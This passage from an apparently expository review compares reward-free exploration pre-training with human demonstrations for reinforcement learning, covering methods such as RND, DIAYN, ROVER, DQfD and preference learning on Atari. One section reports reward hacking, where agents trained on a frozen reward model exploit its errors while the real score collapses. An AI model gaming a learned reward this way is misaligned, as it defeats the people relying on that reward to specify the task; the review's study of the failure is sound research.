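On the four-legged robot, two million steps of pre-training with RND or Disagreement more than doubled the score obtained with random weights. On the arm, all four methods lost much of their early lead as they explored for longer. The results may differ because controlling the legs helps with standing, walking, jumping and running, whereas each arm task rewards one particular position. Longer pre-training brought no improvement or a decline in 9 of the 18 combinations of three method families, three bodies and two kinds of input.

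These tasks are a weak test of learning when rewards are rare, though. Starting from random weights, the walker scored 899 out of a possible 1,000 on standing after 100,000 steps, so rewards cannot have been hard to find. The benchmark mostly measures how quickly a policy adapts once rewards are available, not whether it would ever reach a rare one, such as the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Novel states need not be useful

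An intrinsic reward is computed without reference to the task, so it can favour behaviour that the task doesn't need. DIAYN is the clearest example. When a robot arm had to reach the top left corner, training that started from random weights scored 116. Training that started from DIAYN's policy scored 26 after 100,000 steps of pre-training and 11 after two million.

Laskin and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why skill discovery in general gives weak results. Older test environments ended the episode when the agent fell over, so only behaviours that kept it upright could continue. This gave the agent a hint about the tasks to come. In the benchmark, every episode has a fixed length, so an agent that falls can stay on the ground, and there are many distinguishable ways of lying there. Sixteen of them would earn the full reward of 2.77 at every step, and the agent would then gain nothing by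 learning to walk. Laskin and colleagues suspect that richer sets of skills would help.

Skill discovery sometimes produces a good starting policy. Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, ran DIAYN on the same bodies. Their four-legged robot scored 568 on jumping, compared with 236 from random weights in the 2021 benchmark, but their arm scored only 30 on reaching the top left corner. The same intrinsic reward can produce a good start for one task and a bad one for another, and we can't tell which without the task's reward.

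Unpredictable noise can also trap an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. Suppose a television in the environment shows +1 or −1 at random. The best prediction is 0, which is always wrong by 1, so an agent rewarded for squared error can receive a reward of 1 per step forever by watching. ICM has this weakness. RND is less vulnerable to a television that repeats a few pictures, because its target is a fixed function of the picture, which the predictor can learn. But fresh static keeps producing unfamiliar pictures, and Laskin and colleagues note that RND can have this problem too. Disagreement avoids it by training five predictors and rewarding the variance of their predictions, which is zero once all five predict 0, however noisy the screen is.

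Noise probably did not cause the poor results in the benchmark, because its simulated bodies follow deterministic physics and have no television in view. If noise had been the main obstacle, Disagreement, which resists noise, should also have beaten ICM consistently. On the four-legged robot, Disagreement scored 673 to ICM's 203 with exact coordinates, but 197 to ICM's 325 with camera images. Noise is a concern in environments with moving crowds or flickering screens, but a method that resists it can still produce a poor starting policy.

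### The reward moves on

A novelty reward shrinks as the agent collects it. If a hallway has a room on either side, the agent might explore the left room until RND's prediction error there is small, then move to the right room, where the error is still large. Meanwhile, the predictor may lose accuracy on the left room, making it rewarding again. Training could then alternate between a policy that spends 99% of its time in the left room and one that spends 99% in the right.

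The experience stored during training would cover both rooms evenly, but training keeps only the latest policy. If that policy favours the right room and the task's reward is in the left room, the agent starts reinforcement learning spending 1% of its time in the left room.

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, looked for this pattern in a small grid world with a central room and corridors to rooms on each side. They trained agents with five existing methods, including RND and APT. For each method, they plotted all the experience from training next to 50 new trajectories from one saved policy. Several methods had visited different regions during training, but their saved policies often concentrated on one region at a time. The researchers designed these environments to bring out such failures,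 so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is elsewhere.

In the 2025 study, Ying and colleagues saw something similar in a larger maze. After 500,000 steps, RND had covered about as much of the maze as the skill-based methods had, but trajectories from its final policy stayed close to a single path. They attribute this to the form of the policy. A Gaussian policy, the usual choice for continuous actions, picks a mean action and adds random variation around it, so it can't turn left half the time and right half the time without also going straight ahead. DIAYN's final policy produced more varied paths because each skill number can select a different one, though having only 16 skills limits the variety.

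The changing reward could explain why the arm's scores fell with longer pre-training. An agent that stops after two million steps may be practising stranger positions than one that stops after 100,000. Laskin and colleagues did not measure which positions the saved policies covered, so their data cannot confirm this.

### When there is too much to cover

Even an exploration policy that forgot nothing it had learned would have to divide its time among the states. How much this weakens it as a starting policy depends on the structure of the task.

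In a simplified version of the Minecraft log example, the state is just the number of consecutive attacks so far, from 0 to 60. Each attack raises the count by one, any other action resets it to zero, and it also returns to zero after the agent gets a log. A random policy almost never gets beyond the first few of these 61 states, and only a policy that always attacks visits them all equally often. Maximising coverage would therefore solve this task before the agent had received any reward.

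Now take a maze that forks 20 times, with two ways to go at each fork. It has $2^{20}$, or about a million, dead ends, and one of them holds the reward. To visit them all equally often, the agent has to choose at random at every fork, so perfect coverage is no better than random play and finds the reward about once in a million attempts. A clone that follows the demonstrator's route with 95% accuracy at each fork reaches the reward in 36% of attempts.

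Exploration for its own sake can get an agent through a long sequence of actions, but it helps much less when there are many alternatives to explore. A real Minecraft world has both long sequences and many alternatives. The player's position, the view, the items carried and the blocks already moved all vary independently, and each multiplies the number of states.

The theory of reward-free exploration makes the cost precise for a finite number of states $S$. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues (2020) chooses a state and a time step, makes arrival there the reward, and learns a policy for getting there. It does this for every state and every step of the episode. Then it collects a dataset by playing policies drawn at random from the whole collection. After a number of episodes of order

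$$\frac{S^2 A\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

the dataset yields a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return for any later reward function. $A$ is again the number of actions, and $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ stands for some fixed power of the episode length. The guarantee does not require good data on states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they can hardly affect the return.

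Twice as many states therefore need four times as much exploration. Jin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$, so no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in $S$. If the agent knows the reward from the start, a number of episodes proportional to $S$ is enough. Without a known reward, the dataset has to determine how likely each of the $S$ possible next states is after every action, because some reward function could make any of those probabilities important. A puzzle with 20 on-off switches has about a million states, so $S^2$ is about a trillion, and adding one more switch multiplies $S^2$ by four.

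In a small world with 1,000 states and 60 steps, the collection holds 60,000 policies. If the task rewards one state that an agent can reliably reach, at least one of those policies goes there. Picking a policy at random for each episode therefore finds the reward at least about once in 60,000 episodes on average, while picking every action at random could take exponentially longer.

### Data, features and the final policy

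The theorem guarantees a good dataset, but not that any single policy will be a good start. In practice, the data can be valuable even when the final policy is not. Once the task is known, we can calculate its reward for each recorded step and train a new policy on the result. In *PEBBLE*, too, varied experience is useful in itself, because people compare clips of it.

Reusing recordings from exploration requires a reward that we can calculate from them. Pratticò and colleagues note that in many tasks with sparse rewards, the agent learns of its success only when it reaches the goal. In those tasks, the old recordings help little, and the behaviour of the final policy matters most. The 2021 benchmark empties the replay buffer before training on the task, so it does not measure the value of the exploration data.

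Features, the internal descriptions a network computes from its input, can also carry over from pre-training. An example is the angle of a leg, computed from a camera image. An agent that receives exact coordinates already has a nearly ideal description of the body, so pre-training can help mainly by teaching behaviour. If the agent receives images instead, pre-training can also teach it features. The difference is visible in the walking task for the two-legged body after two million reward-free steps.

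| Start | Exact coordinates | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 748 | 141 |
| Disagreement | 782 | 424 |
| RND | 828 | 321 |
| APT | 759 | 35 |

RND improved the score by 11% with coordinates but more than doubled it with images, so most of the gain with images probably came from better features. The benchmark learned features differently from Liu and Abbeel, which may explain why APT's low score with images seems to contradict their results. The benchmark trained the network to predict the next features and the action taken, while Liu and Abbeel trained theirs to match two altered copies of the same image and to tell different images apart.

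The benchmark also carries over the value network, which by then predicts intrinsic rewards. Their scale may be quite different from the task reward's. For instance, Liu and Abbeel divide APT's reward by its running average, so it comes to about 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value network learns to predict returns near 100. If the new task then gives no reward for a while, the right prediction is close to zero, but the Q-learning target is $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$. Each full round of updates removes only 1% of the excess, so bringing a value of 100 down to 1 takes about 460 rounds.

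Excess value left over from pre-training can change which action ranks highest only if it differs between actions, in which case it favours those that used to lead somewhere new. Resetting the value network removes this problem but discards anything useful it has learned. Laskin and colleagues suspect that better fine-tuning could prevent some of the decline after long pre-training. They did not test this, so we don't know how much of the decline comes from mismatched values.

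### Better coverage in 2025 and 2026

Pratticò and colleagues addressed the moving reward directly. Their method, ROVER, optimises where a single fixed policy spends its time, instead of rewarding whatever happens to be new. It starts from the policy's discounted occupancy,

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t = s)$$

which is the share of time spent in state $s$, with early steps counting more. When the number of states is finite, ROVER's objective is to minimise

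$$C(\pi) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)^2$$

This is the probability that two independent draws from $d^\pi$ give the same state. For the two rooms above, an even split gives 0.5 and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.98. A policy that moves to the next room whenever one becomes familiar scores badly, even if its past experience covers everything.

To calculate $d^\pi$ for a policy it has not yet tried, ROVER learns a model of how actions change the state. This model has no basis for predictions about unexplored regions. Without a correction, it would predict almost no occupancy there, which would count as perfect spreading under the objective. ROVER therefore assigns the missing occupancy to an artificial "sink" state and penalizes it. A low penalty encourages the policy to expand into unexplored regions, while a high one makes it cautious. In an experiment that kept only the most recent batch of data, the policy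 without a sink oscillated between the first few rooms, while the policy with one moved into new rooms and continued to cover the old ones.

ROVER covered both a chain of five rooms and a maze in fewer steps than the older methods. When Pratticò and colleagues restarted data collection with the finished policy, it covered everything again in about a tenth of the original steps. They also report that ROVER gave better starting policies for sparse-reward navigation than standard reward-free methods. However, the agents had only four actions and the worlds were small, and they do not present ROVER as ready for larger problems. In the maze of forks, even an ideal ROVER would choose at random.

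Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, kept a changing reward but estimated more accurately which states are rare. Their method, ExDM, uses a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the states the agent has visited and train the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise. The prediction error becomes the reward:

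$$r_{\mathrm{ExDM}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(s_t, t) - \epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state $s$ with noise of strength $t$ added. The error tends to be high for states unlike those in the training data. A simple Gaussian policy learns to reach such states and gathers the experience. A second diffusion model learns which actions the agent took in each state, so it can serve as a more varied policy.

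In seven mazes, Ying and colleagues measured how much of the area each method covered within 100,000 steps. In the largest maze, ExDM covered 71%, RND 33% and DIAYN 30%. The best earlier method, another entropy maximiser called MEPOL, covered 59%. In one of the simplest mazes, ExDM barely improved on MEPOL, covering 99% compared with 98%.

Ying and colleagues then used the benchmark's standard budgets and added a one-legged hopper. ExDM had the best overall score among 13 reward-free methods, and its results improved substantially as pre-training lengthened from 100,000 to two million steps. So the decline that Laskin and colleagues saw is not inevitable.

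The diffusion policy was more varied, but after fine-tuning it scored below the Gaussian policy, perhaps because 100,000 steps are too few to retrain a diffusion model. In the 2025 version of the method, the benefit varied by task. The fine-tuned diffusion policy scored 921 on standing with the four-legged robot, compared with 392 for random weights in the 2021 benchmark. On running with the two-legged walker, it scored 272, compared with 325 for random weights. The scores come from separate studies, so only the large gap on the four-legged robot is convincing.

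### Compared with demonstrations

Few studies appear to directly compare a reward-free start with a cloned start on the same task. Laskin and colleagues compared pre-trained agents to agents that started from random weights. Ying and colleagues (2026) compared ExDM to other reward-free methods and to other ways of fine-tuning diffusion policies. The best-known Atari and Minecraft studies compare using demonstrations to starting from random weights or to ordinary exploration during training, but not to starting from a policy produced by a long reward-free phase.

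For a single task with a rare reward, the argument for demonstrations is therefore mostly indirect and rests on how differently the two kinds of policy spend their time. In the maze of forks, the clone with 95% accuracy succeeds about 376,000 times as often as a policy that covers the dead ends evenly.

If the reward moves to another dead end, the even policy can do better than the clone. The even policy still finds the reward once in a million attempts, but if the new route differs from the demonstrated one at just six forks, the clone's chance falls to $0.05^6 \times 0.95^{14}$, or about one in 130 million. A person would have to demonstrate the new route as well. Pratticò and colleagues therefore treat pre-training as upfront work to spread over many tasks in the same environment. With enough tasks, and a world small enough to cover, exploration could take less work than demonstrations.

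A fair experiment would train both starting policies with the same algorithm for the same number of steps on the task, and would report hours of human play and reward-free steps separately. It should also include agents that keep exploring while they train on the task's reward, as Go-Explore and Agent57 do on Atari, because these agents don't depend on what a single policy retained from an earlier phase.

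## What did demonstrations add on Atari?

Researchers tested human demonstrations on dozens of Atari games in 2017 and 2018, first with the game score as the reward and then with the score hidden from the agent. In a few games with distant rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, demonstrations let the agent make some progress where it had otherwise made none. In most other games, they gave the agent an early lead that later shrank or disappeared. In some games where the demonstrator played poorly, they lowered the agent's final score.

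### One network that imitates and predicts reward

The agent of Hester and colleagues, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), almost always picks the action to which its value network gives the highest value. Pre-training therefore has to rank the demonstrator's action above the others and also produce values that Q-learning can build on later. It minimises a sum of four losses:

$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}$$

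$J_{DQ}$ is a temporal-difference loss, the squared gap between the network's value and the one-step Q-learning target. $J_n$ does the same with a target that looks ten steps ahead:

$$y_{10} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10}\max_a Q(s_{t+10},a)$$

With this target, a recorded reward takes one update instead of ten to affect the value of a state ten steps earlier. $J_E$ is the imitation loss with a margin, and $J_{L2}$ discourages large weights, which limits overfitting to a small set of recordings.

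The margin is 0.8. If the demonstrator's action has a value of 1.0 and the best alternative has 0.5, the imitation loss is $(0.5 + 0.8) - 1.0 = 0.3$. The loss falls to zero once the demonstrator's action is valued at least 0.8 higher than the best alternative.

Pre-training with the temporal-difference losses alone can teach the network wrong values because the recordings show only a few of the 18 actions in any situation. Suppose the network assigns a value of 5 to an action the demonstrator never took. The Q-learning target uses the highest value in the next state, so the step before gets a target of $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$, and the error spreads backwards through the game. The imitation loss pushes that 5 below the value of the demonstrator's action. The imitation loss would not be enough alone, because it compares actions within a state and does not make the values of successive states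 consistent.

After 750,000 batches of pre-training, the agent starts to play. Its replay buffer then holds both its own steps and the permanent demonstrations, and it samples step $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{0.4}}{\sum_k p_k^{0.4}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the network's last prediction error on that step. The constant $\epsilon_i$ is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own steps. If the network predicts both kinds of step perfectly, it rehearses a demonstration step about 16 times as often as one of its own. If the error on both is 1, the ratio is only 1.3. The balance therefore adjusts itself during training. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the agent sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on, which Hester and colleagues attribute to the agent reaching new screens where the recordings became useful.

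### Forty-two games

A person played each of 42 randomly selected games three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with pure imitation and with PDD DQN, a refined version of DQN that received no demonstrations. They ran each method four times and reported its best average over any three million steps.

Hester and colleagues also changed the reward that all the agents used. DQN normally clips every positive reward to 1, so in Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points counts the same as one worth 10. They used $\mathrm{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$ instead, which turns 25,000 into 10.1 and 10 into 2.4.

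DQfD did better than PDD DQN during the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and PDD DQN took 83 million steps on average to catch up. But when comparing their best average scores, DQfD was ahead in only 20 games and PDD DQN in 22. The gains were concentrated in seven games where DQfD scored more than twice as much as PDD DQN: Atlantis, Hero, James Bond, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Seaquest.

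| Game | Human scores | DQfD | No demonstrations (PDD DQN) | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 3,662 to 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Q\*bert | 80,700 to 99,450 | 21,793 | 20,694 | 5,134 |
| Enduro | 383 to 803 | 1,930 | 2,200 | 135 |
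| Pong | −12 to 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 | −20.4 |

Montezuma's Revenge fits the argument for a warm start well. Imitation alone got some rewards, and adding reinforcement learning multiplied the score by eight, but the agent still reached only about a seventh of the worst human score. In Private Eye, reinforcement learning added nothing to what imitation achieved. Imitation also beat DQfD in Pitfall and Solaris, but lost to it in the other 39 games. DQfD surpassed the best demonstration in 14 games, including Hero, while pure imitation fell short of the demonstrator in every game.

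Hester and colleagues also report that DQfD beat the best previously published scores in 11 games. In four of these games (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar), their own PDD DQN scored higher than DQfD without demonstrations, so demonstrations don't explain all of the records.

### Better features or better exploration?

Where rewards are frequent, demonstrations may help mainly by teaching the network to recognise useful features in the game's images. In *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2017) recorded a non-expert playing Pong, Freeway and Beamrider for five rounds each, with at most five minutes per round. They trained a network to predict the player's actions and used its weights to initialise two reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A3C. This sped up learning in five of the six combinations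 of game and algorithm.

In one test on Pong, a DQN agent started with every pre-trained layer except the output layer, which turns the network's features into a choice of action. The agent lost its head start but converged just as quickly as with the full copy, so most of the gain in training time came from the features. Pre-training on random play instead of human play was worse than no pre-training.

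Only A3C on Freeway did not improve. A3C performs poorly on this game from scratch, and de la Cruz and colleagues attribute the failure to exploration. They transferred only the hidden layers to A3C, so the agent could start with better features but not with the player's tendency to take particular actions, and the features alone were apparently not enough to solve the exploration problem.

Hester and colleagues tested other ways of using the demonstrations on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. One agent began with a replay buffer full of demonstrations, and another kept mixing demonstrations into its training batches. Neither had an imitation loss, and both did much worse than DQfD. A third agent, which used a standard classification loss instead of DQfD's margin loss, came closer to DQfD's performance. Removing the imitation loss or the ten-step loss from DQfD also made it perform worse.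 On these two games, giving the agent examples of rewarded play worked less well than also training it to copy the player.

### Starting near the end of a recording

Salimans and Chen used one recorded demonstration only for its starting positions, without any imitation. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game.

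They explain the advantage with a cliff walk of $N$ steps. At each step one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff, and the only reward is at the end. From the beginning, random play succeeds about once in $2^N$ attempts, or once in a million for $N = 20$. If the agent instead starts one step from the end, it has an even chance of success. Once it has learned that last action, it starts two steps from the end and again has only one unknown action to find. If one success is enough to learn an action, the starting point $k$ steps from the end costs roughly $k$ steps of play, so the whole walk costs about

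$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} k = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

steps, or 210 for $N = 20$. The growth is quadratic instead of exponential. Their experiments with policy gradients on the cliff walk showed the same scaling.

For Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen recorded about 15 minutes of play with a tool that let them reverse time and correct mistakes. The recording scored 71,500 points, and the trained agent scored 74,500 by picking up extra diamonds. The agent also used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known. DQfD had scored 4,740, and the best earlier result in their comparison was 41,098, from an agent trained to reach the same states as a player in a YouTube video.

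This took 128 graphics processors two weeks and about 50 billion frames, 250 times as many as the 200 million on which DQN had scored zero. Salimans and Chen reported in an earlier post that some runs failed to converge and that they could not find settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall.

The agent was also fragile. It scored 74,500 in a deterministic game, using a policy with little randomness. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 at each frame, the average score fell to 10,000, so much of the original score depended on following one route precisely. The agent had to generalise a little, since it could rarely reproduce the recorded states exactly, but it had not learned to play as flexibly as a person would.

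### Recordings of mixed quality

In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) later tested DQfD on Montezuma's Revenge with recordings of different quality. Their expert, an agent trained with RND's novelty reward, scored about 6,400. They mixed its play with random play in three proportions and gave DQfD 100,000 recorded steps of each mixture. They trained a behavioural clone on a million steps of each.

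DQfD and the clone both did well when the demonstrations contained only expert play. DQfD got worse when 20% of the steps were random, and both methods failed when half were. We would expect this, because an imitation loss trains the agent to copy every recorded action, including the random ones.

Song and colleagues' method, Hy-Q, has no imitation loss. It runs Q-learning on recorded and new steps together, starting each new episode at the beginning of the game. If the network overvalues an action missing from the recordings, the agent tries that action, sees the result and corrects the value. Hy-Q did well on all three mixtures and needed less than a tenth as much new experience as RND.

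A recording can help an agent even when its actions are not worth copying. One example is a simulated combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions at each step. One wrong action ends the chance of the best reward, so random play succeeds with probability $10^{-100}$. In one dataset, Song and colleagues recorded states along the correct path but chose the action in each state at random, so cloning the actions is useless. Hy-Q still solved the lock with 500,000 recorded steps and at most 25 million new ones, because the recorded rewards and transitions show which states are worth reaching.

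Hy-Q's success is hard to reconcile with the poor results that Hester and colleagues got without an imitation loss. The size or the source of the data could matter. Hester and colleagues had 17,949 recorded steps of human play on this game, while Song and colleagues had 100,000 steps, at least half of them from a neural network that received the same kind of screen input as the learner. Hester and colleagues note that people may use information missing from the agent's observations, and that imitation often failed to predict the player's actions perfectly, even on its training recordings.

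### Hiding the score

All these agents could learn from the game's score. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues withheld the score from their agents to imitate a task whose reward nobody can program, and used it only to check the results. They covered the score on the screen with a black background and also withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game.

The agent was DQfD, with a reward model in place of the score. Training went as follows:

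1. Train the value network on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches.
2. Let the agent play, cut 500 pairs of clips from its play, and have an annotator compare them.
3. Train the reward model on the answers for 50,000 batches.
4. Train the value network on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches.
5. Repeat 500 times: let the agent play and learn for 100,000 steps, collect more comparisons, and train the reward model for another 6,250 batches.

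The value network trains on the demonstrations twice because the reward model is untrained the first time. The temporal-difference losses need rewards from that model, which learns from comparisons between clips of an agent that can already play a little. In step 1 the reward model outputs small random numbers, so the agent learns mainly from the imitation loss. Ibarz and colleagues describe the rest of the loss at this stage as noise that acts as a regulariser. By step 4 the reward model has been trained on comparisons, and the network can learn values from its predicted rewards.

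Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, and the number per round fell during training to an eleventh of what it had been at the start of play. Three shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. The full schedule covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience.

In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. This made many experiments possible, but the program's answers matched the score more consistently than a person's would. In other runs, contractors with no reinforcement learning experience compared the clips.

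Ibarz and colleagues used the same demonstrations as Hester and colleagues. At 15 steps per second, the demonstrations last 12 to 84 minutes per game, and 20 minutes for Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 comparisons per hour, so 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours.

### Results by game

Ibarz and colleagues used six games from earlier work on preferences and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these three are hard to explore. The table gives average scores with 6,800 comparisons made by the program. "Automatic labels" are the extra comparisons that rank demonstration clips above the agent's early clips.

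| Game | Demonstrator's average | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | DQfD with the real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no benefit from more comparisons | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
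| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in the first four games. In the others they made no significant difference, except in Enduro, where they did harm, and possibly in Seaquest. The Enduro demonstrator averaged only 641 points, and every trained agent beat that, so continuing to imitate the demonstrator held the agent back. The same thing had happened when agents were trained on the real score, with DQfD scoring 1,930 in Enduro and PDD DQN scoring 2,200.

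A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement, and half gave scores similar to the full set. This makes sense if the agent mainly needs to see one route to the rewards, since more recordings of a similar route would add less.

Exploration is not the obstacle in Q\*bert, so the benefit of demonstrations there needs a different explanation. With the real score, PDD DQN reached almost the same result as DQfD. When the score was hidden, demonstrations plus preferences on the shortest schedule beat preferences alone on the full schedule, with about three hours of human playing and judging instead of nine hours of judging. A few thousand comparisons provide much less information than a score at every step, and the demonstrations seem to have supplied some of what was missing.

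The choice of algorithm may matter as much as demonstrations in Q\*bert. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, the policy-gradient agent A3C scored about 13,000 with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, close to the 14,000 achieved here with demonstrations. But the same A3C agent scored zero in Enduro, where the value-based agent scored 1,600.

How often the combined method beat imitation depends on the condition:

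- With demonstrations and preferences, it beat imitation in all the games except Private Eye, which makes eight out of nine.
- It did so under every condition, including the smallest number of comparisons, in six out of nine.
- With about 1,000 comparisons, Ibarz and colleagues count seven out of nine. In their abstract, Ibarz and colleagues also give seven, without stating the number of comparisons.

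In Private Eye, preference training seriously damaged the imitated policy unless it included the automatic labels. These labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt performance in Breakout, where a good player tunnels through the wall and bounces the ball behind it. The demonstrator never did this, so the labels rewarded a weaker style of play.

The abstract also reports superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. In both games, the human used for comparison was a weak player, and the agent outscored that player even without demonstrations.

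### Why rare rewards produce ties

If neither clip contains a reward, the program marks the pair as equally good. Such a tie adds the least to the reward model's loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when the model predicts the same total reward for both clips. A model that predicts the same reward everywhere reaches this minimum on every tie, so it can't learn what the game rewards from ties alone.

In Montezuma's Revenge, random play would earn around 100 rewards over 50 million steps. But the annotator sees only 13,600 clips of 25 steps over the full schedule, which would contain fewer than one of those rewards on average, so almost all 6,800 comparisons would be ties. Learning from preferences alone is even harder than learning from a visible sparse score, because the agent can reach the key without the annotator seeing it happen.

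A better starting policy makes comparisons more informative. If it earns a reward in one clip out of every 100, both clips in a pair contain no reward with probability $0.99^2$, or about 98%. That leaves about 135 useful comparisons out of 6,800, which is few but enough to give the model some examples of reward. Automatic labels avoid ties, and with the full schedule they added 1,000 pairs without taking any human time.

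Comparisons also give little information about how large a reward is. An annotator gives the same answer when comparing 11 points with 10 as when comparing 100 points with 10. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other pairs that happen to link the amounts in between. In Seaquest, the preferences did not properly capture how much more the agent could earn by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface for air, because the reward from extra time spent shooting outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game.

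### Annotators who tried to help

Human annotators produced results similar to the program's in most games, better ones in Beamrider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clips, but the annotators' answers show that they also tried to guide the agent.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This gave the agent a reward before it reached the key, but the reward was for being in certain places and not for continuing to the next one, and the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits". The game takes no points away for dying, but the annotator also marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive.

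In Pong and Breakout, the annotator prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. The reward model had learned what people preferred in clips of under two seconds, which differed from what they would have wanted over a whole game.

Simple labelling mistakes also hurt performance. The annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes at these rates to the program's answers, results on most games changed little, but those on Montezuma's Revenge got considerably worse. The example with one rewarded clip in 100 suggests why. Of its 6,800 pairs, about 6,665 are ties. If the annotator wrongly picks a winner in 5% of these, the reward model receives about 330 false preferences and only about 130 correct ones based on a real reward.

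The comparison between people and the program is imprecise. When Ibarz and colleagues checked the fit of the reward models, they had only one human-labelled run, but they chose the best of several runs for the program.

### Exploiting a fixed reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train an agent on a finished reward model than on one that is still changing. They took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. The new agents were never significantly better than the originals, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they were much worse. The predicted reward rose steeply during training while the real score collapsed.

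The agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, a problem known as *reward hacking*. This can happen when the model's timing is imprecise. A model that predicts each reward slightly early may still match the score well over 1,000 steps. But if it predicts a reward as soon as the figure is close to the key, an agent can collect that predicted reward repeatedly by staying there.

If people keep comparing clips during training, such behaviour shows up in the clips once the agent does it often, and the annotator can mark it as bad. During normal training, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was fixed. Even with good demonstrations at the start, people still had to keep checking what the agent had learned to do.

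### Dependence on the demonstrator

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) criticised this method's imitation loss, which trains the agent to value the demonstrator's actions above all others. They argue that the agent therefore often performs much worse than the demonstrator, even with thousands of comparisons. In the table above, the agent with demonstrations scores below the demonstrator's average in six of the nine games.

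Ibarz and colleagues tried reducing the imitation loss gradually during training. Scores rose in Enduro, which fits the criticism, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The imitation loss therefore can't be the main reason the agent fell short in those two games.

In the games where demonstrations mattered most, starting with an imitated policy was not enough, and the agent needed to keep imitating throughout training. This experiment therefore supports using demonstrations in these games, but it doesn't show that a warm start alone would have worked.

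The agents also depended on the exact appearance of the recordings. The researchers accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play, and this reduced the agent's scores to zero in games where it relied heavily on demonstrations. They tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and stronger regularisation, but this hurt performance significantly.

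Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward model to give higher totals to the better ones, using the same formula as for preference comparisons, and doesn't need the demonstrator's actions. An agent then maximises the learned reward. On several Atari games and simulated robots, it often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. A trend across the ranking can indicate what would be better still, whereas an agent trained by imitation learns to reproduce the demonstrations. But the ranking only shapes the reward, so the agent still has to find the rewarded behaviour.

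### The missing comparison with novelty rewards

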